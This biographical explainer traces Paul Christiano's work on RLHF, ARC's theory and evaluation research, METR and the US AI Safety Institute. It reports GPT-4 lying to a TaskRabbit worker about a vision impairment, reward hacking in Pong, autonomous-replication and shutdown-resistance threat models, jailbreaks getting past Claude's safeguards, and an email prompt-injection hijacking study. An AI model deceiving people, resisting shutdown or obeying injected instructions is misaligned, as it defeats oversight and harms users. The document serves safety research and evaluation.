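# Paul Christiano's career at OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and the US AI Safety Institute

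## What did Christiano do at OpenAI, and why did he leave?

Paul Christiano is an American researcher who works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. From 2017 to the start of 2021 he worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became the main method for training chatbots on human judgments. He founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in 2021 and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. In September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

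Alignment is hard partly because of how developers build AI systems. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. That makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. With a weak model, the result is an invented fact or a useless answer, which someone usually notices. Christiano and others worry more about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because a capable system doing important work could go wrong in ways its users cannot see.

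In reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, the program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to collect more. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a reward formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a program trained on a rough formula may score well without doing the job. RLHF replaces the hand-written formula with one that a second program learns from people's comparisons of outputs.

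### Learning a goal from comparisons

Christiano had been writing about this approach since 2015. Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical because human judgments cost too much. He wanted to remove that objection so that people would discuss the serious ones, which were that evaluators may not understand the consequences of a system's actions and that a system could behave well during training and turn on them afterwards. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that a demonstration with real people would be more convincing.

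Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) published the result as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In their method, an agent, a program that acts in a simulated world, starts by moving more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model then learns to assign numbers to the agent's behaviour so that the clips people preferred get higher totals. The agent trains to increase those numbers as it would a game score. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and these steps all run continuously and at the same time.

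A simple formula links the numbers to the choices. If the rewards in the first clip add up to R₁ and those in the second to R₂, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, that is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%, and equal totals give 50%. Elo ratings in chess convert a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people kept picking the second clip, the gap would shrink and then reverse. Because raters sometimes make mistakes, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

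The reward model is meant to save human labour. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, more than people can score, but a model trained on enough human comparisons can do the scoring instead. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, so human judgment was no longer prohibitively expensive.

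On eight simulated robotics tasks, the agent used 700 comparisons and performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat a standard algorithm that could see the real score. In Qbert, it never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The human-feedback results come from single runs, so differences between individual games deserve little weight.

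The better demonstration involved a task with no existing score. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time in under an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

When the team collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent optimised that part. Collecting new comparisons during training helped, but the method still trained agents hard against an imperfect model of what people want, and this weakness mattered later.

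### From games to GPT-3

Christiano planned to have a version of RLHF for language models by the first half of 2018. He built a prototype in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, but the language models of the time did not look promising enough to scale up. He later judged his schedule about two and a half times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team to work on the problem in 2018. The team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team.

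Christiano seems to have led important alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 but run the team only in the last part of his time there. In *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation wrote more broadly that he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He was the first author of the 2017 paper, but Amodei was his manager then, and Irving started the language-model team. In *AMA* (2021), a public question-and-answer session, Christiano said that he would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team.

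By September 2020 he was the lead of that team, then called Reflection, and it had a strong result. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise posts from the forum Reddit. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to them with essentially the 2017 formula, and trained the summarising model against it. They also added a guard against the kind of trouble seen in Pong:

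reward = rating − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The rating is the reward model's score for a summary. The subtracted term is a penalty that grows when the new model tends to produce text that the starting model would rarely have produced. This keeps the new model's summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

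People preferred the summaries of an RLHF model to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, though the model had only 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Length explains some of the advantage, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human ones about 65% of the time.

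In the 2019 project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, so this time the team gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their judgments throughout. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Christiano set out the next steps in a 2020 recruitment post, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. GPT-3 was OpenAI's largest language model, and the company had begun selling access to it. The Reflection team had seven people, plus about 70 outside workers who provided training data. It put roughly 20% of its effort into applying known methods to the commercial product. Another 60% went to tasks too hard for people to evaluate unaided, such as summarizing texts longer than a trainer has time to read. For these tasks, the team used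 weaker models, each working on a shorter stretch of text, to help people oversee a stronger one. The last 20% went to conceptual work on problems that nobody knew how to oversee and to experiments on debates between people.

He told applicants that this was the real problem and not a warm-up. He also passed on an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and pessimistic writer on AI risk, who had praised the summarisation work as relevant to real alignment problems but still thought the team "pretty doomed". Christiano understood the objection to be that the team was moving the most important difficulties into the vague part of its plan.

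The commercial work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists Christiano among its primary authors for work he did at OpenAI, and gives ARC as his new affiliation. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the team by then. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked competing answers, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

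Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. The researchers said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not to human values in general.

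In 2026 RLHF is still a standard part of training chatbots, though developers combine it with feedback from other AI models and with rewards a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

### The departure

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. He said that spring that he left mainly to return to conceptual and theoretical questions in alignment, as he had always expected to do eventually. He did not think OpenAI was the best place for that work.

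Other departures also affected when Christiano left. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced in *Organizational update from OpenAI* that Amodei, then a vice president, was leaving. Amodei and several colleagues went on to found Anthropic. Christiano said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left around the same time as other people. Many of the people he talked to at work had gone, so he had less reason to stay. The departures had also unsettled OpenAI's safety work, so he thought it was a good time to change his team's management, though he said this might be a rationalisation.

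None of this amounts to a resignation in protest. In the same session, he still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment work. He later wrote, more harshly, that OpenAI had sped up AI progress without adequately weighing the downsides, and that disagreements over this had contributed to many departures, "though not directly my own". His recommendation and his criticism are consistent if he shared some of the concerns and left mainly for the research.

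Of the seven people in OpenAI's Reflection team at the time of the Anthropic split, four were still at OpenAI in 2022 and none worked at Anthropic, according to Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI. This contradicts the common belief that OpenAI's alignment team left for Anthropic. Hilton was an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer had reviewed a draft of his account, but the team's membership is on record. Stiennon and colleagues marked seven of their nine authors as primary contributors to the Reflection project, and Amodei was one of the other two.

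So the belief is wrong about the team but much closer to the truth about OpenAI's wider group of safety-minded staff. Chris Olah, who led research into the inner workings of neural networks, co-founded Anthropic, and by Hilton's own account most of that research at OpenAI then stopped. Critics of his count pointed out that many people who cared about safety had worked in engineering or policy and were never listed on an alignment team. Hilton added a note that the figure did not give a complete picture, and later said he regretted bringing up the split at all.

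### Did RLHF mainly make AI easier to sell?

Some people who share Christiano's worries about AI think his best-known work, on RLHF, made matters worse. A language model that follows instructions is a better product, and better products attract money and competitors. Christiano defended the work in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had advanced AI development as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

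Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet that important commercially. He wrote that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He also thought others would have adopted RLHF once it mattered for their products. His guesses, which he called wild, were that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

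The claim about imitation is the weakest part of this defence. In the InstructGPT study, raters preferred the full RLHF model to a version of GPT-3 trained only on example answers in about 73% of comparisons. The summarisation results were similar. Neither study measured sales, but Christiano's own recruitment post had told applicants that GPT-3's misalignment mattered to OpenAI's "bottom line". Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically towards users in early 2023, as a product that had suffered from a lack of RLHF. That evidence is weak because the account of Bing's training was guesswork and other participants blamed poor training data.

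His argument that others would soon have done the same is stronger. The method was public from 2017, DeepMind staff had helped to develop it, and any company selling a chatbot had a reason to want it. The two men also ended up closer on the size of the effect than they began. Once Habryka explained that the $10 billion was a share of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano said he could probably accept it. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. They did not settle how much of that was due to RLHF and how much to the chat window and the better underlying model.

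Another objection is that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to produce answers that look good to raters, and some of those answers are wrong, as the 2019 summaries had already shown. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, or deliberately use weak raters and check the results with better ones. He added that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic cases of a system misleading its overseers. His reply is fair for researchers but applies less to a company whose product already looks well behaved, though he doubted that visible faults would have pushed companies into deeper repairs anyway.

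Christiano valued the early work on RLHF largely as groundwork for methods in which AI systems help people judge what they cannot judge alone. He did not count progress on RLHF as progress on alignment in itself, and he thought simple versions might prove unworkable for very capable systems. He had expected the later methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but conceded that he had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. The criticism of his work he found most compelling was that alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on approaches better suited to the models they had.

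## What did he build at the Alignment Research Center, and how did METR come out of it?

A few months after leaving OpenAI to do more theoretical work, Christiano wrote on 27 April in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) that he was working full-time on ARC, a new nonprofit for alignment research.

His plan that month was to look for a training method that AI companies could adopt straight away and that would still help with much stronger systems. If he found one, he would publish it, talk to people at the companies, and advise those who were pressing the companies to take alignment seriously. He wanted to hire perhaps two researchers in 2021, starting with theorists, and to double the group's size every year or two if things went well. He thought there was about an even chance that anyone could devise a method that looked on paper as if it should work for powerful systems. He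 said most people around him were more pessimistic.

According to its recruitment notice *ARC is hiring!*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two research staff at the start of 2022, Christiano and Mark Xu. It was looking for alignment methods that would keep working regardless of how large models became or how they worked internally.

### The theory work

In 2021, ARC set out its first big problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may have worked out what happened, but its owners still see a diamond on their screen. If they trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to tell them what they would believe anyway. A model that reports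 what it knows and one that reports what people would believe earn the same reward whenever people can see the truth for themselves, so training on those cases, including with RLHF, cannot distinguish between them.

ARC has since moved towards predicting a model's behaviour from its internal structure. Developers usually measure how often a model misbehaves by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. But if a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of catching it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the alternative ARC is working towards. Researchers would track the structure that forms inside the network during training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if they had never seen it fail, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

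One part of this works for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. ARC has an algorithm that uses the network's parameters to estimate its average output over random inputs, and it is more efficient than sampling. But its accuracy is guaranteed only on average across networks with random parameters, and the dangerous behaviour would come from what a network learns in training. ARC still needs ways to find that learned structure and to handle realistic inputs, such as the questions people type into ChatGPT, as well as a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward. Winer, speaking only for himself, conceded that ARC also has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates of this kind. Five years after Christiano's announcement, ARC is still some way from a method that companies could use on their chatbots.

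### Testing what models can do

ARC's other project had practical results much sooner. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes, who built a team called ARC Evals to test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities. Christiano had said in 2021 that ARC might eventually advise companies on deploying their systems, and this testing was one way to do that.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, not whether it would. Nobody knows how to prove that a model has good intentions, because a model with bad ones could behave well whenever it suspected a test. It is easier to give the model a dangerous task, help it and see whether it fails. If it cannot do serious harm even with help, its developer can put off having to show that its intentions are good. ARC Evals called this a safety argument. Once a model could do the task, the developer would need a different argument, such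 as security strong enough to contain the model or good evidence that it was aligned.

The team focused on autonomous replication. A model with this ability could keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make copies of itself. If such a model also resisted attempts to shut it down, the team saw no obvious limit on the damage it could do.

In a typical test, a program gave the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and the ability to run code. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose a step, the program carried out the step and returned the result, and the cycle repeated. When a step could have harmed someone outside the test, a researcher stopped it and supplied a made-up result.

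On 17 March 2023, ARC published a short update on its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude, which ARC's successor METR still lists among its research. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that ARC had found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. In one famous episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. So the model could deceive a person in a short exchange, but it could not combine enough such steps to replicate.

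ARC had access only to early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them (give them extra training for a particular kind of task). OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, August 2023), which Christiano co-authored, gave a fuller account. The researchers built three agents on GPT-4 and one on Claude and tested each on the same 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a piece of information in a set of files to work they considered nearly as hard as replication itself. The models sometimes refused a task as unethical, and the researchers overrode the refusals because they were measuring ability, not willingness.

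The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they failed to overcome the difficulties they met. One agent researched someone with the same name as the person it was meant to find, and based its next step on the mistake. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate themselves.

They were much less sure about what would come next. Better tools or fine-tuning might produce a more capable agent from the same model, so failing the tests didn't show the limit of what a model could do. They also said that their results gave little assurance about a next generation trained with, for example, 100 times as much effective computing power, unless someone also tested those models during training. The pace of progress justified their caution. METR says in *Why donate?* that the length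 of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate it grows about 35-fold in three years, so a reassuring test result soon goes out of date.

### The separation

ARC Evals had always been mostly separate from the rest of ARC. Barnes ran it, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker, advised it, and its early web page described it as "largely siloed from ARC's other work". It also needed confidential agreements with companies and a growing staff of engineers to do its testing, while the theory group was a handful of mathematicians and computer scientists. By July 2023 ARC Evals could make good use of millions of dollars in extra funding over the following 18 months, according to Giving What We Can, which promotes charitable giving.

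On 19 September 2023 the team announced in *ARC Evals is spinning out from ARC* that it would become a separate organisation in the coming months. On 4 December it took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR described the change as the end of an incubation period at ARC, which fits how the two groups had been working, and there is no sign of a quarrel. Christiano served METR as a technical adviser and board member, though METR's biographical page, *Paul Christiano*, now lists him as no longer affiliated.

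### How independent is METR?

People have questioned METR's independence since its early days. Karnofsky, one of the project's two original advisers, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Christiano had worked under her brother Dario at OpenAI. Karnofsky was also co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which recommended about $1.5 million in grant funding for ARC in 2022. The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of ongoing access that an employee has. He compared this to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks.

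SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it.

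METR is fairly independent of AI companies financially. It lives on donations, takes no payment for its evaluations, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group that pools money from large donors. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million more in commitments over six months. The companies do give METR free access to their models, including tokens, the units in which they meter use. That access is worth something, but with this much donated money METR does not depend on any one company's tokens to pay its staff.

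METR depends on the companies to let it in, because it works by agreement and lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's standard that evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but the operational part is harder to meet because an evaluator of unreleased models needs the developer's cooperation for almost everything.

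The social ties are hard to judge from outside, and the best evidence is probably what METR publishes, which shows that it has been willing to criticise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI in October.

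### Inside Anthropic in 2026

METR now gets far more access than ARC had to GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Then, from August to October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the work took 11 weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

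METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade. It is based mainly on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

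Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. METR was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The evidence for a substantial acceleration is decent, but it is weaker for a doubling and weaker still for the 80% estimate.

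METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and it was concerned that the process could compound, with better AI helping to build better AI sooner.

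Much of the reasoning is missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, and METR's ties to Anthropic matter most here.

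METR did publish conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and that the company's public report understated the acceleration. This is good evidence that METR will contradict a company that gives it access. The objection about authority remains, because METR could publish only what its agreement with Anthropic allowed.

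### Who runs ARC?

The theory group kept the name ARC, but it is hard to establish who has led it since Christiano went into government in 2024. ARC's undated team page lists Jacob Hilton as president and one of three board members, and mentions Christiano only as the founder. Hilton is the former OpenAI researcher who counted how many of Christiano's old team had stayed at OpenAI.

Christiano calls himself ARC's executive director in *Paul Christiano*, his profile for MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. The profile is also undated, but in it he also says he advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the US AI Safety Institute was renamed in June 2025. So he was leading ARC at some point after that. Probably Hilton ran ARC while Christiano worked full-time for the government, and Christiano later returned to the top job. Hilton may have remained president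 under him, since their titles are different.

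## Why was his government appointment disputed, and what did he do in the post?

Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The Commerce Department had set it up five months earlier, on President Biden's instructions, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute was small; in March, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had announced up to $10 million to establish it. It could test AI models and publish advice, but it could not stop a company from releasing a model.

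On 16 April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests on frontier models, focusing on capabilities that mattered for national security, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. He would also advise on how to run such tests and reduce any risks found. His staff profile, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), describes the job in the same terms. Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director, though some later accounts call Christiano the head of the whole institute.

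### The reported revolt

In March, before the appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano got the job. It relied on at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had made the threat.

The only person who commented by name was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation outside NIST. Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to NIST. He also sympathised with the scientists. NIST was known for careful, well-grounded measurement, and it now had to test for risks that were still hypothetical. Kaushik hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove away NIST's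 best scientists.

A week later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called the affair a mutiny. Raimondo appointed him anyway, and in April Ars Technica reported on both critics and defenders of her choice. No NIST employee seems to have objected publicly by name, and nobody has confirmed a resignation over the appointment. Some staff were probably unhappy, but there is little evidence of a revolt.

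### Effective altruism and Anthropic

VentureBeat reported that staff feared Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism, an offshoot, gives priority to humanity's long-term future. A longtermist might rank preventing human extinction above most present-day problems, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Effective altruism's reputation had suffered since the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known supporters.

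Critics thought people with these views worried too much about a future AI catastrophe and too little about harms that researchers can already measure, such as bias and misinformation. This is a reasonable concern about how a small agency spends its money, but a weaker objection to Christiano in this job, because biological weapons and cyberattacks are ordinary national security concerns and the president had already told NIST to work on them.

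His connection with Anthropic was a more concrete problem. In 2023 the company made him one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and was due to elect a majority eventually. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Even so, Christiano could hardly help choose Anthropic's directors while testing its models for the government. He confirmed in an email to TIME that he had resigned from the trust before taking the job.

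He also stopped running ARC and left METR's board, though METR does not say when. These steps ended his formal duties to organisations with a stake in the institute's work, but he still knew Anthropic's founders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI.

### The manner of the hiring

One of VentureBeat's sources alleged that NIST had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing. The decision reportedly came directly from Raimondo, although the post was not political. Kaushik replied on X that a quick hire was something to celebrate, since the executive order had set tight deadlines.

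In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already written to NIST to complain about a lack of transparency in how the institute did business. VentureBeat reported that NIST had not announced a competitive process for research grants connected with the institute, and that the lawmakers were particularly concerned about a planned partnership with RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, served with Christiano as a trustee at Anthropic until that month.

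The letter was about grants, not jobs, so it isn't evidence that anyone bent the rules for Christiano, but it makes the suspicion easier to understand. An unannounced hire from the same circle was bound to look bad, even if he was the best candidate.

### What did "50 percent" mean?

Much of the coverage focused on one prediction: the Daily Beast wrote that Christiano saw a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated the figure when he was appointed, and noted that people had called him a former "AI doomer". If he really thought human extinction was as likely as not, and had no good evidence for it, scientists at a measurement agency had some reason to be alarmed.

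The number came from an interview published in April 2023 on a podcast that mostly covers cryptocurrency, Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). Christiano gave two figures. One was a 10–20% chance that misaligned AI would lead to a catastrophe for the human race. The podcast's co-host, Hoffman, publicised that figure in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* and thought even that was reason to sound the alarm. The other, 50/50, was Christiano's estimate of the overall chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level, and "doom" covered much more than extinction.

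He published a fuller set of estimates within days, largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. "Powerful AI" here means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | His estimate in 2023 | How he arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% from systems that people build, 7% from later systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as more destructive wars |
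| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from those other deaths, 15% from other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dictatorship |

The 50% in the headlines clearly corresponds to his 46% estimate of a bad future. In more than half of those futures, most people are still alive ten years on. In about half, AI never takes over, and people ruin things in some other way with the technology's help. His 20% figure covered any case in which more than half of humanity died within ten years, so his figure for everyone dying in that time would have to be lower, and The Daily Beast had more than doubled it.

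Such forecasts are largely speculative, as Christiano acknowledged. He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his work, and he advised against deferring even to that. He had little sympathy for people who were confident either that AI takeover would be a serious problem that was hard to fix or that it would not.

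His new job did not depend on these guesses, though. A tester's beliefs about the year 2040 don't change the result of a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. Christiano's beliefs could affect which tests he chose to run and how he read an unclear result, which is a good reason to publish methods along with scores. His record here was reassuring, because ARC's testers had looked for autonomous replication in GPT-4 and reported that they did not find it.

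### Testing models before release

The institute couldn't compel companies to share their models, so it needed their cooperation. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The companies also agreed to work with it on research into risks and ways to reduce them.

The first large result came from a joint test with the UK's AI Safety Institute. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October and reported their findings in November. They examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, tested how well its safeguards held up, and compared it with other models available at the time.

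In the American cyber test, Claude had to find and exploit weaknesses in 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a difference too small to show which was better. Claude did better at AI development, averaging 57% against the best comparison model's 48% on tasks that involved improving another machine-learning model. On that scale, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the best that people had achieved. Claude's lead was smaller on the British institute's software engineering tasks, at 66% against 64%.

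The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases by using publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers questions it should refuse. Researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models, so this was not unique to Anthropic. But it is hard to see favouritism in a public report of how easily people could get around the company's protections.

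The two institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited and that, as with ARC's tests, more effort might have revealed greater capabilities in the model. A month later they reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of the same hacking challenges, five more challenges than Claude had.

In January 2025 the institute published an experiment on agent hijacking. An AI agent that reads a user's email may obey instructions in an attacker's message, such as an order to send the user's files elsewhere. Again testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institute took an existing set of simulated office tasks and wrote new attacks aimed at that model. The strongest attack in the original set had succeeded 11% of the time, which would have made the agent look fairly safe to a company that ran only the standard test, but the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

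The institute also wrote guidance for developers. In July 2024 the Commerce Department released the first draft, on managing the risk of people misusing powerful models. It recommended that developers work out how someone might misuse a planned model, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and deal with it before release. After release, they should watch for misuse and respond to it. A second draft in January 2025 added detail on biological and cyber risks and on models that anyone can download. The guidance was voluntary, like everything else the institute did.

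It is hard to say how much of this was Christiano's own work. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, the foundation credited him with work on evaluating frontier models, including for national security, and on ways to reduce the risks. That matches his job description, and he probably had a large part in the tests. But the institute usually presented the results as its own, and it is not publicly known whether he worked on the tests of Claude, which took place soon after he left Anthropic's trust.

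### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on his first day. In February, Vice President JD Vance spoke of moving away from AI safety, which observers took as a sign that the institute's focus would change even if it kept its staff, Axios (2025) reported. The administration was also preparing to lay off government workers who were still on probation, including most of the institute's staff, according to Fortune (2025). Kelly, the director, left in February.

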